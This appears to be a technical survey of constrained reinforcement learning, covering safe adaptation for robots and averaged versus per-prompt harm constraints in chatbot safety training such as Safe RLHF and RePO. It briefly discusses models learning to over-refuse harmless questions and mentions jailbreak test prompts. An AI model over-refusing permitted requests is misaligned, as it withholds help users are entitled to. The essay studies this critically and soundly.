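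If the predictions hold, the agent starts choosing a policy at random before each episode, running the candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise. It keeps comparing the averages with the predictions for this mixture, and raises α each time enough episodes agree with them. If the episodes disagree, it discards the candidate, returns to the safe policy alone, and tries the candidate with the next highest prediction.

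The slack of the safe policy limits α. Suppose the budget is 1 collision per trip and the safe policy averages 0.2. If the candidate might average as many as c collisions, the mixture complies whenever 0.2(1 − α) + cα ≤ 1:

| Highest cost the candidate might have | Largest safe value of α |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 100% |

At first the agent knows only the largest cost that any policy could have. As it gathers episodes from the mixture, its upper estimate of the candidate's cost falls and α can rise. Ni and Kamgarpour give an explicit schedule in which α approaches a value close to 1 exponentially fast. (The printed formula for the rate seems to lack a factor of ε, without which it would exceed 1 and α would shrink.)

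Trying the candidate with the highest predicted reward first keeps the agent from settling too early. The right candidate's predictions are accurate, so with high probability the agent doesn't eliminate it. Any candidate the agent tries earlier has a predicted reward at least as high. If that candidate achieves its predicted reward within budget, the agent can keep it even though it came from a different task. If it doesn't, the agent eliminates it based on the comparison.

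Ni and Kamgarpour define safe exploration as compliance by every policy that the agent runs. Here each of those policies is a mixture, so its expected cost is averaged over the draw made before each episode. If α is 8% and the candidate causes ten collisions per trip, the mixture still complies because the other 92% of trips have almost no collisions. Low costs in one task can no longer offset high costs in another, but low-cost episodes can still offset high-cost episodes within the same task. A designer who wants each deployed candidate to be safe by itself therefore needs the candidate, not just the mixture, to comply in the new task.

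The schedule is also very slow with the constants in the proof. Before each increase, the agent needs

$$\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2v^2}$$

episodes, where K is the total number of episodes and v is the mixture's predicted slack. With γ at 0.9, δ at 1%, ten million episodes in total and a slack of 1 out of a possible 10, that is about 70,000. A delivery robot that made fifty trips a day would wait almost four years for each increase, and it would need sixteen increases to get α above 90%.

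### How much data adaptation needs

To return a compliant policy whose reward is within a constant multiple of ε of the best, while exploring safely, the agent needs a number of samples from the new task of order

$$\frac{C_{\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}(\mathcal D,\delta)}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5},$$

up to logarithmic factors. C is the covering number for the task distribution 𝒟 at the radius in its subscript. The best existing method that explores safely without any training phase needs |S|²|A|/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶) samples.

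A smaller margin ξ slows adaptation because the safe policy has less slack for trying candidates. With a fixed, finite number of tasks, halving the margin eventually quadruples the number of samples. In a family that varies continuously, the covering number also grows, since the covering radius is proportional to both ξ and ε. If one parameter varies, such as friction, halving either ξ or ε multiplies the bound by eight. With d parameters, the factor is 2^(2+d).

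The bound for learning from scratch grows by only a factor of four, so the advantage over it shrinks as the designer asks for more accuracy. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training brings little benefit when many parameters vary uniformly.

They also prove a lower bound of the same form. For some task distributions, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it can query any state and action directly instead of running whole episodes. This holds for any algorithm that must return a near-optimal, compliant policy, whether or not it stays safe while learning, so staying safe during adaptation doesn't make the rate any worse in these hardest cases.

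### The gridworld test

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method on a 7×7 grid. The agent receives a reward of 10 for every step it spends at the goal and incurs a cost of 10 for entering an unsafe square. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the budget for the discounted cost is 1.5. Tasks differ only in noise, the probability that a random move replaces the intended one. The noise lies between 0 and 0.5 and is drawn from a truncated normal distribution centred on 0.3. When noise is low, the best route is short and passes between two unsafe regions. With more noise, the agent is more likely to slip into one of them, so the best route follows the edge of the grid.

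Ni and Kamgarpour used the optimal policy for a noise of 0.5 as the safe policy, because any policy that is safe at the highest noise is also safe at every lower level. They compared their method on ten sampled tasks with Xu and Zhu's method and with DOPE+ and LB-SGD, two safe-exploration methods that have no training phase. All four methods started from the same safe policy, and they report that all four explored safely. Their method's regret, the total reward it lost compared with the best policy, was about half that of the best competitor.

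The halved regret suggests that a library of policies speeds up adaptation, but the test is much easier than the problem the theory addresses. One number describes each task, the simulator is exact, a linear programme finds every optimal policy, and the safe policy follows from the ordering of the noise levels. If friction and floor plans varied together, finding the safe policy would probably be the hard part.

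Even here, the theory requires a large library. With costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin can be at most 0.15, so the neighbourhoods must be so small that covering the whole noise range would take about 1,900 tasks. A distribution concentrated near 0.3 would need fewer.

The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on regret. The plotted cost is an average over ten runs, each with a different task, so slack in some runs could hide a violation in another. Even if all ten tasks were safe, the 95% confidence upper bound on the unsafe share of the task distribution would be about 26%. The ordering of the noise levels is better evidence that the safe policy complied.

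### Tasks outside the covering set

The full guarantee covers both safe exploration and regret, and holds with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, where C is the covering number. With a covering number of 10 and δ at 1%, this lower bound is only 53%. Reducing δ to 0.1% raises it to 95%, but if the covering set has ten tasks, the stopping rule in step 3 then requires about 380 million sampled tasks. Simulating that many might be feasible for a small grid, but hardly for a detailed model of a robot.

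This single probability includes the draw of the new task as well as chance during training and testing, so it allows a rare task to be unsafe every time. The covering step may leave a fraction 3δ of the samples uncovered, and after allowing for sampling error, up to about 6δ of the task distribution can lie outside every neighbourhood. If δ is 0.1%, that could be about six buildings in a thousand.

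Those six are unlikely to be typical, because the covering step picks the task with the most uncovered neighbours each time, so the tasks left at the end are the isolated ones. A building with an unusual combination of ramp, polished floor and glass doors is more likely to be among them than an ordinary corridor. Under the simultaneous Slater condition, some policy is safe in that building too, but the algorithm trains its safe policy only on the covering set.

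The safe policy has enough margin to be a safe starting point for a task just outside the covering set. Its cost rises by at most L times the distance from a covering task, and the neighbourhoods are small enough that it stays within budget out to at least eight times their radius. For a task much further away, the theory does not guarantee that the policy stays within budget.

Suppose the safe policy exceeds the cost budget in such a task. Its measured cost then doesn't match the prediction in any library entry, so the agent discards the entries one by one while it continues to run the unsafe policy. The published algorithm has no rule for an empty library. A designer could easily add such a rule by comparing each batch of episodes with all the entries at once and having the robot stop and call for help if none fits.

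A real robot may also differ from every simulator that training could sample, as in the SPiDR example, where all the simulators had the same wrong probabilities. The covering number describes only the training distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour leave test tasks from a different distribution to future research.

### Safety while the task is still uncertain

Li and colleagues include uncertainty about the task in the safety calculation by assessing safety over the information state, which pairs the agent's physical state x with its belief b about which task it is in. For example, a robot approaching a corner at speed may be safe if it is nearly sure that the floor is dry, but unsafe at the same place and speed if it is less sure.

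Suppose cornering fast causes a crash half the time on a slippery floor and never on a dry one. If the robot assigns equal probability to the two floors, it has a 75% chance of cornering fast without crashing. It can first test the brakes, which make it skid with probability 0.8 on the slippery floor and 0.2 on the dry one. One test without a skid raises the chance to 90%, and two raise it to 97%.

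Li and colleagues learn a safety value Q(x, b, a), the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. It satisfies

$$Q(x,b,a)=g(x)\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a'}Q(x',b',a')\Big],$$

where g(x) is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, and x′ and b′ are the next state and the updated belief. Because the formula includes the updated belief, an action that reveals the task has a higher safety value. In the ten buildings where the robot must turn left or right, turning left at once is safe with probability 0.9. If the robot can read a sign that identifies the building first, reading it has a safety value of 1.

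This approach can handle some cases that the simultaneous Slater condition excludes. Ni and Kamgarpour's safe policy chooses its actions from the physical state alone, and no such policy complies in all ten buildings if the robot has to turn. A policy that also uses its belief can comply in all of them, as long as some safe action provides enough information before the robot has to commit to a turn.

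The equation is hard to learn from directly, because a value of zero everywhere also satisfies it. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, whose only solution is the probability of staying safe until an episode ends, if the episode has a chance 1 − γ_h of ending after each step. Discounting understates distant dangers. With γ_h at 0.99, a policy that is certain to crash after 300 steps has a safety value of 0.95. The value falls as the crash gets closer, but this helps only if the robot can still avoid the crash.

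Their algorithm, ISDAC, approximates the belief with a neural network that takes the agent's recent experience as input. It trains one policy to earn reward and another to maximise the safety value. If the reward policy proposes an action whose safety value is below the threshold 1 − δ, the safety policy chooses the action instead.

In training, a single multiplier also pushes the reward policy towards the threshold on average over all tasks. Slack is small because a safety value can't exceed 1, but a rare task could still be unsafe with the multiplier alone. The override provides most of the protection for individual tasks because it checks each action separately.

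The override can miss unsafe actions because the algorithm evaluates each action under one guess about the task, drawn from the belief, whereas the theory uses the whole belief. A robot that is unsure whether the floor is wet may draw "dry" and judge a fast corner safe. Checking several guesses and using the lowest safety value would be more cautious.

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on a simulated running robot, with three random seeds. In one environment, the robot had to run forwards or backwards as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, which had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 while staying under 1.5, so the limit conflicted with the reward in about half the tasks. They compared ISDAC with PEARL, a standard meta-learning method that ignores safety, and with a version of PEARL that uses a multiplier to limit expected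 cost.

PEARL earned high rewards but had severe constraint violations. The multiplier reduced the violations but left them well above zero, while ISDAC kept them near zero and earned competitive rewards. The plots also show several tasks separately, including some where the target speed is over the limit.

These results support checking every action, but they don't test belief-dependent safety. Within each environment, only the reward changes between tasks, while the speed limit and the robot's dynamics stay the same. The safety value therefore doesn't depend on what the robot believes, and a filter that ignored the task would work just as well. A test with hidden differences in friction, or with obstacles in different places, would show whether the belief helps.

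Li and colleagues left out the methods of Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu because they couldn't get satisfactory performance from them with the training data they allowed. They suggest those methods may need more data because they adapt by updating the policy's parameters, whereas ISDAC keeps its parameters fixed and updates only its belief.

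## Averaged and per-prompt constraints in language-model training

When a developer trains a chatbot to be safe, each prompt is a task. The prompt sets the start state, the model's response is the episode, and the cost measures how harmful the response is. The model reads the prompt, so it is task-aware and can be safe on every prompt by refusing harmful requests and answering the rest. Even so, most constrained safety training limits only the average cost across prompts.

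### Safe RLHF

Chatbots usually learn from human feedback in two stages. Annotators first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The chatbot then trains by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

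In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

The cost model assigns a number C(x, y) to response y on prompt x. Zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe, so harmful responses should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The training objective treats 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as roughly the probability that the response is unsafe, so the cost is roughly the log-odds that it is unsafe.

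Dai and colleagues first write down a very strict constraint, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the model might give to any prompt. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d.$$

Dai and colleagues use a CMDP with an averaged constraint and a single multiplier. They describe the budget as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but a limit on average cost controls that probability only loosely.

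Researchers applied the method for three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small seven-billion-parameter chatbot. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the model with new prompts and added the successful ones to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The method also improved the combination of helpfulness and harmlessness more than training with any of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100.

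The 2.45% is pooled over all the test prompts. If the prompts were split evenly among the 14 categories of harm, a model could have this rate by giving harmful answers to about a third of the prompts in one category and to none in the others.

### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A model's response to the first has a cost of −10 and its response to the second has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of zero even though its second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". An averaged constraint on a robot likewise lets slack in one task offset excess in another.

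Learned costs make this problem worse because they have no lower bound. At a cost of −5, the estimated probability that a response is unsafe is about 0.7%, and at −10 it is about 0.005%. The first response is safe for most purposes, but the second provides twice as much slack to offset unsafe responses. If unsafe responses have a cost of 5, the averaged constraint allows half of all responses to be unsafe when safe ones have a cost of −5, and two-thirds when safe ones have a cost of −10.

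The effect of an averaged constraint also depends on the mix of training prompts. Dai and colleagues included prompts that had nothing to do with safety. If the cost model gives negative costs to ordinary answers about cooking or grammar, adding more of those prompts loosens the constraint on questions about weapons.

To test for compensation, Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above zero, close to zero and below zero. On the third set, the model met the averaged constraint before any safety training, yet nearly half its responses were unsafe, and Safe RLHF did not make it safer. In the runs they report, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with a few under their own method.

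### Rectified Policy Optimization

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only positive costs. It replaces the averaged constraint with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\max(0,\ C(x,y))\big]=0.$$

Requiring the average positive cost to be zero is equivalent to the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues began with, because an average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. In the two-prompt case, the average positive cost is 2.5, and the model cannot reduce it by changing its response to the first prompt.

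Each training update has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of prompts, generate responses and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. Split the batch into safe responses, with a cost of at most zero, and unsafe ones.
3. For safe responses, change the policy to raise reward and ignore cost. For unsafe ones, raise reward minus λ times cost, and divide by 1 + λ to keep the two halves on the same scale.
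4. Add a small multiple of the batch's average positive cost to λ, up to a maximum.

The split is necessary because the policy update uses advantages, which compare a response with the model's usual response to that prompt. A response can be less harmful than usual and still be unsafe, so dropping the negative advantages would not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

The penalty weight λ never falls, whereas a Lagrange multiplier can. Lagrangian methods rely on strong duality, which Slater's condition guarantees. A model that refused everything would probably keep the expected cost of every prompt strictly below the limit, because refusals have negative costs. But no policy can bring an average positive cost below zero, so no policy can strictly satisfy the rectified constraint. Peng and colleagues therefore expect strong duality to fail.

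When training penalises departures from the starting behaviour with strength β and λ is fixed, the best policy divides the probability of a response with positive cost C by e^(λC/β), relative to an equally helpful safe response. Raising λ makes unsafe responses rarer, but no finite λ rules them out. There is no value at which λ should settle, so it makes sense for it only to rise.

In practice λ is capped, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. If the average positive cost were 5, the published update rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, would raise λ from its starting value of 1 to the cap in 28 updates. After that, RePO penalizes positive cost at a fixed rate, and a response's reward could still outweigh its penalty.

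RePO's constraint is stricter than a per-prompt constraint in the sense used for robots, which would limit the expected cost of each prompt. Suppose a model answers one prompt safely nine times in ten, at a cost of −5, and harmfully the tenth time, at a cost of 20. The expected cost for that prompt is −2.5, so the model satisfies the per-prompt constraint, but RePO penalises every harmful answer. This is a good reason to prefer RePO's version when costs can be negative, because a per-prompt average would let safe answers offset harmful ones to the same prompt.

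### Results on two small models

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, comparing RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains directly on preference data, first for helpfulness and then for safety, and also aims to limit expected cost. The table gives the change in average reward relative to the starting model, the average cost, and the percentage of safe responses according to the cost model and to GPT-4.

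| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
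| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF easily met the averaged constraint on both Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, but 9.4% and 23.3% of its responses, respectively, were still unsafe. RePO cut these shares to 3.9% and 8.5%.

RePO also had lower average costs, so some of the improvement could come from more caution on every prompt. On Alpaca-7B, the average cost differs by only 1.35. A drop from about 10 to about −15 in each of the 5.5% of responses that account for the difference in safety would explain the whole gap, so RePO may have changed little except the unsafe responses. On Llama3.2-3B, the same calculation requires a drop of 37 per response, which seems too large, so RePO's other responses there probably became safer too.

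Every policy that is safe on each response also meets the averaged constraint, so the best policy under the averaged constraint must earn at least as much reward as the best policy under the per-response constraint. Safe RLHF earned less reward than RePO on both models, so its training did not find the best policy under the averaged constraint. One possible reason is that the multiplier could not fall below 1 in the Llama3.2-3B run, so training kept penalizing cost even when average cost was well below the limit.

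The training runs also differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues trained the RePO model themselves but used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released after their first round. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues ran both methods but gave RePO more than twice the learning rate. They present the comparison as a test of the effect of counting only positive costs, but these differences make it a rough test.

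The cost model that judged the responses was the one that RePO trained against. When Dai and colleagues tested that model on labelled data, it classified 95.62% of responses correctly, so its error rate is about as large as RePO's remaining unsafe share on Alpaca-7B. This makes the GPT-4 ratings a useful check. They cover 100 of the same test prompts and four other sets, and for Alpaca-7B the percentages of safe responses were:

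| Prompts | No training | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training prompts | 48.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Physical safety | 16.0% | 22.0% | 33.0% | 49.0% |
| Hateful speech | 19.8% | 42.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Controversial topics | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Malicious instructions | 15.5% | 66.3% | 61.2% | 84.7% |

RePO was safer than Safe RLHF on all five prompt sets, but about half its answers to the physical safety prompts were still unsafe. These prompts contain misleading premises, such as a request for reasons to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model on the four other sets because it might judge unfamiliar prompts inaccurately. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a negative cost, RePO does not penalise the answer, so a strict constraint can't correct this kind of failure.

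GPT-4 also compared pairs of responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. On prompts from the training source, it preferred RePO's Alpaca-7B 63% of the time and Safe RLHF's 18%. For Llama3.2-3B, it preferred each method's model 42% of the time, so RePO's advantage was less consistent in these comparisons than in the safety percentages.

These results are early evidence because both models are small by current standards, each final comparison seems to use one training run per method, and the prompts are single questions, mostly chosen to provoke unsafe answers. A test on harmless questions that sound dangerous would show whether RePO achieves its safety partly by refusing too much.

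### The case against constraining every response

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, deliberately keep the averaged constraint. They argue that enforcing the constraint on each sample would require a worst-case limit over all possible responses, which leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". A maximum is brittle because one noisy score can determine the whole update. RePO avoids this weakness by averaging the positive costs over the batch. Their human comparisons didn't include RePO, so they didn't test whether the objection applies to it.

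Their own objective is close to RePO's in form. It subtracts a fixed multiple of the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C]-d\big).$$

RePO takes the positive part of each cost before averaging, while this objective averages the costs first. With a budget of zero, the two-prompt case has a penalty of 2.5λ under RePO and none under this objective.

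Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the reward's largest possible absolute value, the best policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within it. (If rewards can be negative as well as positive, the proof seems to need twice that λ.) With R_max at 10 and ε at 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000, but they use a moderate value in practice. The result also assumes that training finds the best policy.

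Their method also limits compensation through its cost model, which estimates the probability of harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this cost can't be negative, even a very safe answer can fall below the budget by no more than the budget itself. On this scale, the costs of −10 and 5 become about 0 and 0.99, and their average of about 0.5 would exceed a budget of 0.1. That budget also means that at most 20% of responses can have an estimated probability of harm of 0.5 or more, but that 20% could consist of every answer to one kind of prompt.

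Safe RLHF's cost model was replaced because it was found to react to words more than to meaning. Part of the cause may be that the model is trained to rank responses as well as to label them safe or unsafe. With five responses to a prompt, it learns from ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the comparisons can push the cost of the least safe of several harmless responses above zero, which marks it as harmful. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, the cost model scored 0.07 on Safe RLHF's responses, while human judges scored 0.89.

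Pandit and colleagues also tested Safe RLHF on 1,000 prompts of their own. The same cost model classified only 94 of its responses as safe, though human experts judged at least 714 safe. In the RePO experiments, a Safe RLHF cost model had classified about 90% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Much of the difference is probably due to the prompts, since Pandit and colleagues included many disguised or indirect requests.

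A faulty cost model does more damage under a per-response constraint than under an averaged one. With an averaged constraint, a false alarm uses up some slack, but other answers can make up for it. With RePO, a harmless answer that the cost model marks as unsafe is penalised in full however safe the other answers are, so the language model learns to refuse harmless questions. This seems to me a stronger reason for caution about per-response constraints than the difficulty of optimising a maximum.

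Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred it for harmlessness 677 times to 455 and for helpfulness 602 times to 503. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, its own cost model classified 106 of its answers as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Since both the cost model and the objective changed, these comparisons can't show which change helped.

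### More certainty about the average

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples, so a model can appear to meet the budget by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which sets aside some prompts before training. It trains on the rest under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. It then measures the trained model's costs on the held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average. If the bound is over budget, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

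In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was over budget. With that many trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is 9.5%, just below the allowed 10%. In a separate test with one run per budget, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

The guarantee applies only to the average cost, not to the cost on each kind of prompt. Suppose 1% of 4,000 held-out prompts belong to one rare kind, the model always answers these harmfully at a cost of 20, and every other answer has a cost of −1. The average cost is −0.79 and its 90% upper bound is about −0.75, so the model passes with a budget of zero.

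Pessimism weakens compensation during training. The standard deviation term increases the penalty on each extra unit of cost for responses with above-average cost and reduces it for the others. With a batch of 64 and the paper's other settings, K would be about 0.7. The penalty on extra cost would then be about 2.4 times its ordinary size for a response two standard deviations above the average. For responses more than about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, there would be no benefit in reducing cost further. This is a side effect of guarding against unlucky samples, and it shrinks as batches grow.

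The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common after release.

### Limits on the tail

The averaged constraint is still the usual starting point. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same average but adjusts the model's output during generation, without retraining. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the average as a relaxation of a limit on the model's outputs.

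Several newer methods limit the unsafe tail of the cost distribution instead. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. It requires first-order stochastic dominance, meaning the trained model must be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost, so very safe answers can't offset a larger share of harmful ones. But the comparison pools all prompts, so the model could become safer on one topic and equally less safe on another without changing the pooled distribution. The paper reports better harmlessness than its baselines with competitive helpfulness.

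*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method for reward, risk-averse RLHF, which maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of responses. This discourages very poor answers but doesn't enforce a separate safety budget.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) studies how to fine-tune a safe model for a new task, such as solving maths problems, while keeping its safe behaviour. It measures the loss of safety on each example as the drop in the log-probability that the model gives to a known safe answer. The constraint allows this drop to exceed a threshold τ on at most a fraction α of the examples.

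A count of violations has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth upper bound that rises in proportion to the drop. With the main experiments' threshold of 0.1 and fraction of 5%, the formula simplifies to a limit of 0.005 on the average positive drop. This is nearly RePO's constraint with a small budget in place of zero, and that budget restores the margin that Slater's condition needs. The constraint also limits the size of the exceptions, since up to 5% of examples could drop by 0.1 but only 0.5% could drop by 1.

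At each step, their algorithm checks whether the ordinary fine-tuning update would move the model towards a violation too quickly and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents this. It has no multiplier that builds up over time. They tested it on three models with four to nine billion parameters, with harmful examples making up half the fine-tuning data, and report that it outperformed existing defences. The permitted 5% could still all concern one subject.

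*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to a separate constraint for every task, because it gives each training example its own constraint and multiplier. In its safety experiment, the probability of a refusal must be above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every harmless one. Over-refusal therefore violates a constraint, whereas RePO handles it through the reward model.

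The constrained training problem isn't convex in a neural network's weights, so the multipliers that solve the dual problem may not lead to a good model. Hounie and colleagues add a quadratic penalty for constraint violations. This standard technique, called an augmented Lagrangian, can close the duality gap in some non-convex problems.

Second, some examples are mislabelled or conflict with the rest, and a strict limit on each of them could make the model worse. The algorithm can therefore loosen the limit on an individual example, with a penalty proportional to the square of the amount. Exceeding one limit by 1 incurs the same penalty as exceeding a hundred limits by 0.1, so the penalty favours small violations spread over many prompts.

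On small language models, they report smaller tails in the distribution of violations, with performance largely preserved. Each multiplier is tied to a training example, so a new prompt has none, and the safety of the model's response depends on how well the model generalises from similar examples.

### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent can send emails, edit files or run code, so its mistakes can cause harm directly. Its tasks also vary more than a chatbot's prompts, because each comes with its own tools and permissions. An agent could therefore meet a pooled budget while frequently violating the constraint in one rare kind of task.

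No published method seems to train such an agent with a separate cost budget for each task or environment. The closest is an experiment by Hounie and colleagues in which a model must choose between answering directly, asking a follow-up question, reporting that the right tool is missing, and calling a tool. Each training example has a minimum probability for the correct choice and a maximum for each wrong one. These limits apply to a single decision rather than a whole job with many steps. Lamb and colleagues limit overspending on whole jobs but pool the different kinds of job.

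Other training methods for agents put safety into the reward. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, train agents in a simulated tool environment, with rewards that depend on how they handle harmless, malicious and sensitive requests and tool outputs. *RUBAS* (2026) scores complete runs on safe tool use, safe tool arguments, a safe final response, and helpfulness. It reports better safety on several benchmarks while preserving the agents' usefulness. Such rewards can distinguish kinds of harm in detail, but without a limit on each task, an agent can still offset a bad run on one task with good runs on others.

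*LCO* (2026) uses a language model to list each task's safety risks and turn them into written instructions for the agent. These constraints can fit the task closely, but training does not enforce them and compliance is not measured against a budget.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) evaluates agents without training them, but it defines violations for each task, which is one thing per-task training would need. Each test case includes an instruction, a starting state, a set of tools and a hidden judge that checks for side effects the task forbids. The benchmark reports success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal separately, so a high success rate can't hide unsafe actions.

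Part of the difficulty is that estimating a rare violation rate takes hundreds of runs of the same job, and each run may involve dozens of model calls. A chatbot's cost model avoids this by scoring each response.

Counting only positive costs, as RePO does, doesn't help when the cost is the number of broken rules, because that number is never negative. If the budget is zero, the averaged and per-task constraints are then the same, because the average can be zero only if the cost is zero in every task. They differ only when the budget is above zero. The developer then has to decide which tasks may use the budget, and has to measure each task's cost to enforce that decision.
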